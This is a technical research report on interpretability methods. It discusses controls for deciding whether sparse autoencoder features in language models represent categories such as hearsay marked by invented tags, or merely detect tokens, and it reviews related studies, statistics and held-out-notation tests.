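The keyboard sentence mentions the tag without using it. One such sentence isn't enough, since a feature might fail to fire on it only because "[R]" follows "labelled" rather than a complete statement. Sentences like "[R] marks hearsay in this corpus" make poor controls because they are about reports, and a feature for that topic could reasonably fire on them.

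Mentions are a fair test only if the language model's training text includes some. If every "[R]" in that text follows a report, training gives the model no basis for treating the keyboard sentence differently, and even a genuine category feature might fire on it. English cue words don't have this problem, because they also appear in ordinary uses, such as "wait" in a sentence about buses. For an invented tag, the experimenter has to add some mentions to the training text, using different sentences from those in the test.

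Inserting the tag into unrelated text is easier in bulk, but it can fail as a control when the marker is invented. Adding "wait" to a recipe doesn't turn it into an argument, but adding "[R]" to "The kettle is on the stove" makes it a report under notation A, so a category feature should fire. Insertion is a control only where the notation gives the tag no meaning, for instance in a question, if the experimenter has reserved the tags for statements. In notation C, a symbol in front of a statement always marks it, so putting "◆" before random statements wouldn't work as a control.

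A dummy tag is a third marker, such as "[Q]", that the experimenter adds to random sentences as often as "[R]" and in the same place. The token R is similarly meaningless in NoReverse, a language from Kallini and colleagues. A feature that fires on both "[Q]" and "[R]" responds to final tags in general. If "[Q]" gets its own feature, as clean as the one for "[R]", then a clean feature is not evidence that the model has learned a meaning for a tag.

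The control that takes the most compute is to train a new language model and a new SAE on a second copy of the corpus, in which each "[R]" or "[W]" tag is chosen at random. A researcher who searches the new SAE for a "reported" feature will still find one that separates the two tags perfectly. The SAE from the original corpus therefore has to do better than the new one on another test, such as untagged paraphrases.

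| Control | Example | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | "Press the key labelled [R]" | a detector for the exact token |
| Insertion | "Where is the kettle [R]?" | a detector for the token at the end of a sentence |
| Dummy tag | "The bridge fell [Q]" | a detector for any final tag |
| Random tags | "[R]" or "[W]" by coin toss throughout the corpus | a score that tokens and their positions could produce alone |

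These controls have forerunners in research on probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave every word type a random label and trained a probe to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorising words. They proposed judging probes by selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. As noted earlier for random parts of speech, that comparison is uninformative with two tags, so random tags have to vary by sentence rather than by word.

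Maudslay and Cotterell, in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), trained probes for sentence structure on ordinary text and tested them on grammatical nonsense like Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The probes did worse on the nonsense, though usually still better than simple baselines, so they had relied partly on the meanings of words. This test is closer to a paraphrase control than to a lexical one, because it keeps the structure and removes the familiar words.

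### Injecting tokens into ordinary text

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the insertion control on English cue words in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, the preprint of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* This report covered the paper's theory and main result earlier, under the final title.

They first chose candidate features in the usual way. For each configuration (a model, a layer and a reasoning dataset), they took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 texts from the Pile, a large general collection, and cut each to 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each text and ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. The top 100 became the candidate "reasoning features". Sixty-four tokens are roughly 50 words, which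 is short for an argument, so this ranking may favour features that respond to the phrasing of reasoning texts.

For each candidate, they then listed the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts and inserted three of the top ten into texts from the Pile. They put the tokens at the front, scattered them, swapped them for existing words or added them as a comma-separated list. Four other methods inserted pairs or triples of tokens, or brought along the words that usually came before. With 500 altered and 500 unaltered texts, they calculated

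$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{injected}} - \bar{a}_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

and classified the feature by its largest $d$ across the eight methods. The table shows the cutoffs and the range of results over the 14 main configurations, which cover two Gemma-3 models and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The AUC column is a conversion that assumes bell-shaped distributions, which SAE activations don't have, so it is only a rough guide.

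| Class | Effect size $d$ | Rough AUC | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 0.71 or more | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.64 to 0.71 | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | below 0.56 | 10–55% |

The first three classes together make up the 45–90% of features that the paper reports as activating after injection. "Activating" overstates the effect for the weakest class, because at $d = 0.2$ a text with the tokens gets a higher activation than one without them only about 56% of the time. Without that class, the range is 29–75%, which is still a lot of features for three inserted tokens to affect.

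Picking the best of eight methods could have inflated the results, but probably not by much. With 500 texts on each side, $d$ varies by about 0.06 by chance, so a method with no effect would reach 0.2 less than once in a thousand tries. Comparing only with unaltered text is a more serious problem, because any three out-of-place words might disturb a feature somewhat. Inserting unrelated tokens into another set of texts would show how much.

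The paper gives its 45–90% range for 22 configurations, but the range holds only for the main 14. Shares in the other eight run from 43% to 96%. These eight appear to be six configurations with additional models and two that repeat one configuration with a different ranking method. The effect was much weaker in two of the additional models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where at most 8% of the candidates were token-driven in the strict sense and the average $d$ was below 0.3.

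In the one configuration for which Ma and colleagues compare the methods, putting the tokens at the front had the largest effect for about 70% of the features. Nothing comes before those tokens, so the model can't draw on earlier text when the feature fires on them. The front would be an odd position for an invented tag that normally ends a sentence, and the test might miss a feature that fires only when a tag follows a complete statement.

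### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some candidate features didn't respond to injected tokens. Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of these per configuration using Gemini 3 Pro, which received each feature's top tokens and strongest passages and proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detected. In each round, Gemini then wrote five passages that contained the hypothesized pattern without any reasoning, and five that paraphrased the feature's strongest reasoning passages.

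A passage without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature reached more than half of its highest activation on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. The procedure stopped after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified the feature. It classified none of the 248 features in the main configurations as genuine reasoning features, and it classified 236 as confounds with high confidence.

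One feature in Gemma-3-4B responded to words like "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text. It fired on "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately" and on similar instructions for curling hair and ironing shirts. The injection test missed this feature because it isn't tied to one token, but it still responds to something far narrower than reasoning.

Three counterexamples alone are weak evidence against a feature, because even one that fired wrongly on only one passage in ten would produce at least three false positives in 50 attempts about 89% of the time. The speed of the search is better evidence. Among the 153 features for which the paper gives round counts, 75% needed no more than two rounds, so at least three in ten of the passages of each kind succeeded for those features. The case is presumably weaker against the three features that took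 all ten rounds.

Whether the counterexamples are valid depends on what counts as reasoning. Packing china in a sensible order is a kind of planning, and *Beyond Token Scale* counts planning as a reasoning relation. Some of the paraphrases are also debatable. In one original, the writer works out that a problem about Jane's stickers calls for subtraction. The paraphrase just states that it does, which keeps the arithmetic but arguably drops the reasoning step that the feature might have been responding to. The counterexamples also depend on a single language model, which proposed the hypotheses, wrote the passages and gave the verdicts.

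An invented notation would avoid much of this, because its rules determine which sentences are reported. The experimenter could give the writing model those rules, ask for sentences that contain "[R]" without a report, and check the answers automatically.

### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, reach a far more favourable conclusion about features that they selected by vocabulary. They compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with formal solutions to the same problems, looked for words that were much more common in the reasoning, and settled on ten, which express uncertainty, reflection or exploration. Their hypothesis is that such words mark moments of reasoning inside the model. If $\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is feature $i$'s average activation in a window around these words (two tokens before and three after) and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$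 is its average elsewhere, their measure is

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\, H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

The factor $H_i$ is the entropy of the feature's activity over the ten words, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It penalises features that depend on only a few words. A feature active near a single word gets a factor of 0, so its score can't be positive. One that is equally active near two words gets $0.30^{0.7} \approx 0.43$, and one that is equally active near all ten gets 1. This guards against exact-token detectors in much the same way as a second notation does. It can't exclude a feature that in effect follows the list of ten words, because the score rewards following that list.

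Galichin and colleagues manually inspected the 200 highest-scoring features of an SAE for layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B and found 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model by adding a feature's direction at twice its maximum activation while the model wrote. They tried all 46 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and kept the nine that raised accuracy most and one that shortened the answers. They tested these ten on two more benchmarks, the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and the science questions of GPQA Diamond, taking a majority vote over four answers each time.

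The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where one feature raised the score from 53.3% to 66.7%, or 13.4 percentage points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so this means 20 correct answers instead of 16. Even if steering had fixed four problems and spoiled none, a sign test would give a $p$-value of 0.125, and this was the best result among ten features. More persuasive is that six of the seven features in the published table improved on all three benchmarks, by 1 to 4 points on GPQA Diamond. (The gains on MATH-500 count for less, since it had also served to choose the features.)

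The paper links the gains to longer reasoning. One feature lengthened the model's reasoning by 14% to 21%, depending on the benchmark. But the feature with the 13.4-point gain shortened it slightly on all three benchmarks, so length can't be the whole explanation.

Ma and colleagues used the same SAE for one of their three main models, where 77% of the candidate features from one dataset and 59% from the other responded at least weakly to injected tokens. However, they ranked features by contrast with ordinary text, not by ReasonScore, so those candidates may include few of the 46. They tested steering on a different model, Gemma-3-12B, with only three features. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell for two features and stayed the same for the third. On GPQA Diamond it fell for all three, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. Ma and colleagues call such changes minimal in their summary, but 13.6% is well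 below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering probably damaged the model's output.

The two sets of results are compatible. Steering tests the effect of strengthening a feature, whereas injection tests what makes it fire. A feature that detects and promotes "wait" could pass the steering test and fail the injection test, because a model that writes "wait" more often may go on to check its work. Ma and colleagues make this argument themselves. They dispute the inference that a feature represents reasoning because steering it improves scores. Running the injection and counterexample tests on the 46 features would address that inference directly.

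Galichin and colleagues report another result that is hard to explain if the features are simple token detectors. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, then continued its training with the reasoning model, reasoning text, or both. They counted one of the 46 features as present if the new SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. When they used reasoning text with the base model, 4% of the features were present. When they used both reasoning text and the reasoning model, 51% or 60% were present, depending on which was introduced first. A detector for "wait" should appear whenever the SAE's training text is full of "wait", regardless of which model processes the text.

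But fine-tuning could also have changed the direction in which the model writes "wait", and the comparison would then miss a detector that existed before fine-tuning. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold could miss rotated directions. The design would still suit invented tags well. A researcher could train one SAE on a language model that learned the tags and another on one that never saw them, using the same tagged text for both. Features common to both SAEs would reflect the text rather than anything the first model had learned about the tags.

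### What token identity can do alone

An untrained language model is a more drastic baseline, because it has learned nothing for its features to represent. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They then had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features per SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing, which tests whether a label picks out the right tokens.

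In many settings, the labels for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Training made more of a difference in the smallest, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap in a one-layer model. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. This suggests that the scores come from the fixed starting vector that even a model with random weights gives each token, enough of which remains after the layers for an SAE to detect.

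The labels given to features in two networks that had learned no English illustrate the token artifact. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model before any training, one feature fired on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Its label began "Nouns denoting people who train others". In a fully randomised copy, a feature that fired on "Stark", including the "Stark" in "Starkville", got a label about people or entities with authority over something.

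Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In the random models it stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens, while in the trained models it generally spread out in later layers. Some trained-model features combined a wide spread with an accurate label, suggesting they respond to something more general than a word. On tagged text, this measure has the same weakness as the share of activation on a feature's strongest tokens, discussed earlier. Repeating the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the language model would be more useful. The SAE would very likely find a feature for "[R]" there too, and that feature's AUC on tagged sentences would show that a perfect score is little evidence that a feature represents the category.

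*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE instead. One baseline fixes each feature's output direction at a random value, and another fixes the encoder weights, which largely determine when a feature fires. A third, milder baseline trains the output directions but keeps each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This milder baseline scored close to ordinary SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for the accuracy of labels and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model's output. But it isn't very random, since a cosine of 0.8 leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length open to learning. The stricter baselines did worse, explaining about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE.

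The paper's most relevant test for lexical controls picks the single feature that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and uses it to classify new texts. At one sparsity setting, accuracy was 0.70 for both ordinary SAEs and SAEs with random decoder directions, and still 0.65 for SAEs with random encoder weights. The paper suggests that with tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance.

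Its experiments don't look at individual tokens, but a rough calculation shows what this could mean for tags. Suppose the average activations at "[R]" and "[W]" are as far apart as a typical activation is from its own group's average, and the scatter within each group is equal in all directions. Along a random direction, the gap divided by the standard deviation is then a draw from a standard normal distribution. The largest of 73,728 draws, the size of one dictionary in the paper, is about 4.2, which gives an AUC above 0.99. A contrast-based search could therefore find a nearly perfect "reported" feature among untrained directions.

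### What firing on an injected token implies

If a feature fires on a token in unrelated text, the token is enough to activate it. It doesn't follow that the feature responds to nothing else. The invented activations below belong to a feature that responds to both the tag and the category:

| | Report: "According to the radio, the bridge fell" | Instruction: "Press the red key" |
|---|---|---|
| With "[R]" added or mentioned | 6 | 4 |
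| Without a tag | 2 | 0 |

Under a lexical control, the feature would count as token-driven, because the control uses only the right-hand column, where the activation rises from 0 to 4. But in each row, the report scores 2 higher than the instruction, so the marker doesn't explain all of the feature's activity, and the equation that defines a token artifact doesn't hold. "Reported events" is still a poor label, since a keyboard instruction with a tag activates the feature twice as strongly as a report without one. Ma and colleagues similarly caution that their results don't rule out features that mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features.

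The activation figures for one layer of Gemma-3-12B are consistent with such mixtures. Injection raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 of real reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, against 144 for reasoning text. A few very active features probably dominate the mean, and for many of the others the inserted tokens seem to account for only part of the response. The reasoning texts may also have contained more of the trigger words, so we can't tell from these figures how much the context added.

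A better comparison holds the token fixed. For an invented tag, one would collect many sentences that contain "[R]", half reports and half mentions, and calculate the AUC from the feature's activation at the tag alone. A pure tag detector should score about 0.5. A higher score means the words before the tag affect the feature, but not necessarily through the category. The feature might only distinguish tags that follow a complete clause from tags that follow "labelled", so some mentions should also follow a complete clause, as in "The key is stuck: [R]".

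## Testing on notations kept out of training

A marker-value reader passes the test on notations A and B because it detects the sign each one uses for "reported". It doesn't detect the signs of notation C, so it should respond the same way to "◆" (reported) and "◇" (witnessed). A category feature should still respond differently to them, provided that the language model represents what the symbols mean.

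The notation has to be new to the SAE, even if its characters are familiar. Web pages use "◆" as a bullet point, so an SAE trained on them may well have a feature for it. That is fine as long as the training data never used "◆" to mark hearsay. The standard encodings of the two symbols differ only in the last of three bytes, so a tokenizer that splits rare characters into bytes may give them the same first token, and the difference would appear only at a later one.

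### Two ways to introduce the notation

The simpler way is to explain the notation in a prompt, for instance "◆ marks what the writer heard from others, and ◇ marks what the writer saw". This leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so the SAE is still applied to the model it was trained on. The prompt shouldn't mention the old markers. If it equated "◆" with "[R]", the model might carry information from "[R]" to "◆" and activate a feature that only detects the "[R]" tag.

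A second prompt can then swap the two meanings, so that "◆ The bridge fell" is a report under one prompt and an eyewitness account under the other. A feature that activates more strongly on "◆" regardless of its meaning has an AUC of 1 under the first prompt and 0 under the second, while a category feature should score well under both. A fixed notation doesn't allow this test, because its marker always indicates the same category.

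The prompt could also show how the marker is used through example sentences, such as "◆ According to the radio, the ferry sank". The model may then carry information about "radio" forward to the next "◆", and a feature for broadcasting could pass the test under both prompts. Varying the sources in the examples makes this less likely.

The researcher can instead train the language model briefly on text in notation C and leave the SAE unchanged. This is closer to how the model learned notations A and B, but it alters the SAE's input activations. The researcher should check that the SAE still reconstructs them well and that the feature still works in A and B. Otherwise, if the feature fails to activate on "◆", that could be a side effect of the training. Training two copies of the model with opposite meanings for the symbols would serve the same purpose as the two prompts.

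A fixed SAE can have usable features for things missing from its training data. *PEAK* (2026), a study of image generation, trained an SAE without any prompts about the character Mario, then found features for him by comparing prompts with and without him. Using these features to erase Mario made him much harder to recognise in the generated images and left other objects largely intact. However, the study used Mario prompts to choose the features, whereas a test on a held-out notation must choose the feature without using that notation.

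*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns that training an SAE to reconstruct activations doesn't guarantee how its features behave on unfamiliar data. On a small set of images, a linear classifier trained on the original representation reached an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.998. The best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 for one type of SAE and 0.752 for another. Part of the gap may be due to differences in the supervision that the classifier and the SAE features received. Still, the classifier check suggested earlier for two notations is worth extending to a third, held-out notation by training on A and B and testing on C.

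### What the model has to show first

If the feature doesn't separate "◆" from "◇", the model may not have understood the symbols. The researcher therefore has to test the model's behaviour first, for example by showing it "◆ The bridge fell" and asking whether the writer was there, then repeating the test with the two symbols' meanings swapped. The researcher should also set the pass mark for this test before looking at the feature. Otherwise, they may be tempted to blame the model for any result that doesn't fit the label.

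| Does the model understand the symbols? | Does the feature separate them? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the feature isn't tied to the trained markers |
| yes | no | the feature follows a list of trained markers, or the SAE uses a different feature for notation C |
| no | no | none, since a category feature would fail too |
| no | yes | the feature responds to a surface property of the symbols, or the behavioural test was too hard |

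The second row is stronger evidence against the feature after training than after a prompt. A model that has just read an explanation might look up the meaning only when it has to answer a question, so "reported" may never appear in the activations of the sentence itself. After training on many such sentences, the model is more likely to represent the category as it reads. Passing with a prompt alone is therefore impressive, because the model must have worked out the symbol's value from context and represented it in a direction the SAE already had.

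### Random symbols in place of boldface

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) reports a behavioural test of this kind on emphasis. In English, stress can change whether a sentence is true. If Mary gave a book to her teacher and a book to a friend, and gave her teacher nothing else, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is emphasised, and gave each pair a context that makes one of the two sentences right. The pairs cover six constructions, including sentences with "only" or "too" and answers to questions.

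The first experiment used eight familiar ways to mark emphasis, such as capitals, boldface and italics. The second replaced them with ten random strings of three to five characters. Each string appeared before the emphasised word and, in reverse, after it, as in "Lucy only @;%swam%;@ yesterday". There were 282 sentence pairs for each string, or 2,820 in total. Both sentences in a pair contain the same string, so a preference for certain symbols can't help the model choose between them.

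Pasternak tested 17 models with 600 million to 35 billion parameters in three ways. The first test compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. The second showed the model both sentences and asked which was better, once in each order. The third showed the model one sentence at a time and asked whether it was acceptable.

With the familiar markers, accuracy was highest when the models chose between two sentences. Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3% and 91.7% on two versions of the prompt, and Qwen3.5 27B scored 91.3%. Accuracy generally fell with the random strings, but all 17 models still gave the right sentence a higher probability more often than chance. The larger models also scored well above chance when they chose between two sentences, and accuracy fell less with this method than with sentence probabilities. Accuracy on the yes-or-no question was close to chance.

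The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of behavioural test. A researcher who had asked only the yes-or-no question would have concluded that none of these models understood the new markers. Small models did better when tested on probabilities than on explicit questions, while some large ones did best when asked to choose between two sentences. A study of notation C should try both tests before attributing a failure to the model.

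Some of the success may be due to the form of the markers. Strange punctuation around a word makes it stand out even to a reader who has never seen that punctuation, but nothing about "◆" suggests hearsay, so a model needs an explanation or some training to understand it. When Pasternak removed the context, the larger models did much worse, though they still did slightly better than chance, presumably because some words are more natural to emphasise than others.

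These results are about behaviour, so they don't show whether any SAE feature that responds to emphasis in boldface also responds to emphasis marked by random strings. A researcher could test this with the same sentences by choosing an emphasis feature using only boldface and italics, then checking whether the feature responds to the emphasised word when it is surrounded by a random string.

### Sixteen names and eight new ones

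The closest SAE experiment holds out names instead of notations. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the model's activations at the last word, "to", in 2,000 such prompts built from 16 names. For each name, at least one feature was far more active when that person was the recipient than when they were the giver, with a difference of at least 28 units in average activation.

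Munigety then tried eight new names that are each a single token: Anna, Mark, Lucy, Peter, Emma, Tim, Kate and Paul. The model still scored the right name higher in every prompt, by about the same margin as before. But the most active feature was now feature 103 for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, feature 179 for Lucy and Emma, and feature 181 for Peter and Paul. None of these was among the ten features that had best distinguished recipients from givers.

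This result matches the second row of the table above, where the model handles the new material but the selected features don't transfer to it. If someone had labelled one of the ten features "the recipient", testing on the new names would have shown that the label was too broad. The test would not have ruled out a narrower label such as "Mary is the recipient".

The result is less surprising for names than it would be for notations. The model has to distinguish Mary from Jane because it has to produce a particular name, but nothing requires it to distinguish two signs for "reported" once it has read them. The search also looked for the best feature for each name, which favours features specific to one name. Ranking features by their lowest score across names, like ranking by the lowest AUC across notations, would have favoured shared features.

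Munigety suggests that the SAE had also learned more generic features for names, which the selection method missed. Features 103, 179 and 181 represent recipients only if they are also less active when Anna or Peter is the giver. Because these three features were chosen using the eight new names, only a further set of names could serve as held-out evidence for them.

GPT-2's tokenizer splits longer names such as Beatrice and Mortimer into two or three tokens, and Munigety considers the method much less applicable to them. A held-out notation should therefore split into about as many tokens as the training notations do. Otherwise, a failure could be due to the tokenizer.

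### People and changed letter sets

Psychologists have tested people on new notations since the 1960s. In artificial grammar learning, participants memorise strings of letters, such as MSVRX, without knowing that rules determine which letters can follow which. They then judge whether new strings obey the rules. In a transfer experiment, participants judge strings of different letters against the same rules.

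*Transfer of implicit knowledge across domains*, by Dienes and Altmann, describes a 1969 study in which Reber found that people memorised new strings more easily if they had already studied others from the same grammar, even when the new strings used different letters. Reber concluded that the knowledge was abstract. In 1995, Altmann, Dienes and Goode tested transfer between senses. People who had studied letter strings judged 56% of sequences of musical tones correctly, and people who had studied tones judged 54% of letter strings correctly. Untrained people scored 49% and 50% respectively.

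Brooks and Vokey explained transfer by the similarity between individual items, arguing that people remember whole strings and notice analogies between them. For instance, BDCCCB resembles MTVVVM because each begins and ends with the same letter and contains another letter three times in a row. On this account, people store the original letters and abstract from them only when they meet the new string.

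Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, showed that transfer doesn't require remembering whole strings. Their models stored only the pairs or triples of letters in the training strings. Given a string in new letters, a model accepted it if some consistent one-to-one translation into the old letters produced only familiar fragments. If VX and XV are the only known pairs, BFBF is acceptable because it could stand for VXVX, but BFFB isn't, because every translation would contain a doubled letter. A model with triples and the starts and ends of strings got 66% right on the material from the first two experiments of 1995, where people got 55%. Pairs alone were usually not enough. Such a process could therefore explain transfer, though this doesn't prove that people use it.

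Later experiments found narrower causes of transfer. In *The Transfer Effect in Artificial Grammar Learning* (1999), Tunney and Altmann replicated the 1995 result and traced it to a single cue that let people reject some ungrammatical sequences. Without that cue, people could no longer tell grammatical sequences from ungrammatical ones in the new domain. In *The basis of transfer in artificial grammar learning* (2000), learners knew a lot about the order of elements in the vocabulary they had studied, but transferred to a new vocabulary only if the grammar contained repeated elements.

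Reber's original finding is harder to explain without abstract knowledge. Redington and Chater (1996), in *Randomly Changing Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, call it the only unequivocal evidence for such knowledge, because their models can't reproduce an advantage in memorising. *A Dual Simple Recurrent Network Model for Chunking and Abstract Processes* still describes the question of abstract knowledge as controversial.

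The dispute suggests that a feature could pass on notation C without representing reported events, by following a pattern that all the notations share. If reported sentences are rarer than witnessed ones in every notation, a feature for "the less common marker" would pass, much as repetition carried over from one letter set to another. A feature for "the symbol explained first" could also pass if the prompts always explain the hearsay symbol first. The researcher can prevent both problems by balancing the frequencies of the markers and varying the order in which the prompts explain them.

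The other possibility is that the model translates the new notation into the old one during the test. It could map "◆" to "[R]" and activate the feature for "[R]" without connecting either symbol to hearsay. A held-out notation can't rule this out, because a correct translation would activate the feature in the right places. Only paraphrases in ordinary English can show whether the feature responds to hearsay when no symbol marks it.

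The experiments with people also show why a baseline is necessary. Untrained participants sometimes score above chance, up to 60%, probably because they learn during the test what a typical string looks like. For an SAE, the baseline is the feature's AUC on the same sentences without the prompt that explains them, and it should be 0.5.

Redington and Chater also recommend a crossover design, in which two groups study different grammars and then judge the same strings. Dienes and Altmann used one with 48 volunteers and 58 test strings, half from each grammar. Each string was grammatical for half the volunteers and ungrammatical for the rest, so the volunteers as a whole could average above 50% correct only by using what they had studied. Swapping the meanings of "◆" and "◇" applies the same idea to a model.

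### Choosing the feature before the test

Before testing on notation C, the researcher should choose the feature using notations A and B, and fix the layer, the direction of the effect and the rule for combining tokens. If the researcher instead scores every feature on C and reports the best, the result will look good even if no feature represents the category.

For a feature with random activations and no ties, the AUC on $n$ reported and $n$ witnessed sentences has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

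$$\sqrt{\frac{2n+1}{12n^2}}$$

The best of 16,384 such features will typically be almost four standard deviations above the mean:

| Sentences of each kind | Level that one random feature exceeds 5% of the time | Typical best of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

An AUC of 0.73 on 50 sentences of each kind would be strong evidence if the feature had been chosen in advance, but one would expect the best score in a whole dictionary to be that high from noise alone. This calculation assumes that the features are independent. Real features overlap and are mostly at zero, so chance would usually inflate the best score less.

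More sentences reduce this noise, but they don't remove features that reliably respond to the symbols themselves, such as a feature for filled bullet points. Suppose 1% of the dictionary responds to just one of the two symbols, and half of those features respond to "◆". About 82 features would then separate the sentences perfectly, no matter how many sentences were tested. If a second held-out notation had the same odds and were independent of the first, only 0.4 features would be expected to pass both tests.

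### Counting notations instead of sentences

A thousand sentences in notation C can establish precisely how a feature behaves in that notation, but they are only one test of whether it generalises to new notations. Redington and Chater criticise studies of artificial grammars for a related mistake, which they call the "item-as-fixed-effect fallacy". If every participant sees the same strings, the results may depend on those strings, and adding participants doesn't rule this out.

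A feature that has passed on notations A and B already responds to unusual markers, so it may be more likely than most to respond to "◆" or "◇" for some superficial reason. If it does, it has a 1/2 chance of preferring the right one and passing by luck. With five new notations, the chance of passing them all by luck falls to 1/32, or about 3%. A researcher who tests 20 such features should still expect about 0.6 of them to pass all five by luck, so it is better to test only one. Swapping the symbols' meanings removes this kind of luck, but the result could still depend on something else about notation C, such as its markers coming first.

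The uncertainty of an average score shows the same thing. Let the score be the share of sentence pairs in which the reported version activates the feature more strongly. If the true score varies between notations with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and single pairs vary around it with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then the standard error for $N$ notations with $M$ pairs each is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2}{NM}}$$

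With invented values of $\tau = 0.15$ and $\sigma = 0.4$, testing 100 pairs in one notation gives a standard error of 0.155. Testing 1,000 pairs in that notation reduces it only to 0.151, while spreading 1,000 pairs over ten notations reduces it to 0.049.

Pasternak treated both the marker and the sentence pair as random effects, so the analysis treats the ten strings as a sample from a larger set. The recipe allows 9,288 opening strings, and the results apply to markers of that type. They don't automatically extend to suffixes or to symbols at the front of a sentence. A study of invented markers could draw its notations from a broader recipe that varies the characters, form and position, and then randomly choose which to hold out.

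A study with only a few notations can hold out each one in turn. Each turn requires a new SAE, because the held-out notation must be missing from the SAE's training text. The features of one SAE may not match those of the next, so each feature is tested on only one new notation, and the average result measures how well the search method finds features that generalise.

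## Reading a marker and using it

The tests so far show when a feature fires but not what it does. An SAE's encoder determines when a feature fires and its decoder determines what the feature writes, so a feature could fire on every reported sentence in every notation and still write a direction that no later layer responds to.

Suppose that $y$ is some measure of the model's output, such as the log-odds that it answers "no" when asked whether the writer of a sentence was there. If a researcher adds a small amount $\alpha$ of the feature's direction $d$ to the activation $x$, the output changes by roughly

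$$\Delta y \approx \alpha\, d \cdot \nabla_x y$$

The gradient $\nabla_x y$ is the direction in activation space that raises $y$ fastest. If $d$ is perpendicular to it, a small change along $d$ has almost no effect on $y$, no matter which sentences activate the feature.

The direct way to find out is to change the feature's contribution and watch the output. Steering adds the direction during generation, and ablation removes whatever the feature was contributing:

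$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha d, \qquad x_{\text{ablated}} = x - f d$$

Here $f$ is the feature's activation at that token. Ablation changes nothing where $f$ is zero, so it tests whether the model uses the feature in text that activates it. Steering can be applied to any text, even text that never activates the feature, so it tests only whether the direction can affect the output.

### Personality scores in a bracketed tag

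The closest case to an invented marker is an experiment that one author described on an online forum in August 2026. The author fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, on conversations whose opening instructions contained a bracketed tag. The tag scored five personality traits, for instance "N=0.90" for high neuroticism. The training text didn't explain the scores, but the replies expressed the personality they described.

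The author then varied the neuroticism score over ten values and looked for SAE features whose activation at or near the digits rose and fell with the score. Several had correlations of around 0.9. They looked like features for numerals, quantities or measurements, and steering them produced little or no reliable change in the model's behaviour.

For comparison, the author built a steering direction from the difference between activations on high-trait and low-trait prompts. Adding it reliably raised the neuroticism of the replies, according to an independent rating. The author also selected features that distinguished anxious, ruminating text from calm text, and measured how well both groups of features aligned with the steering direction:

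| | Features that track the number | Features for anxious or calm text |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection onto the steering direction | 0.027 | 0.158 |
| Median rank in the dictionary by alignment | 7,695 | 70 |
| Number among the direction's 32 largest components | 0 | 11 |

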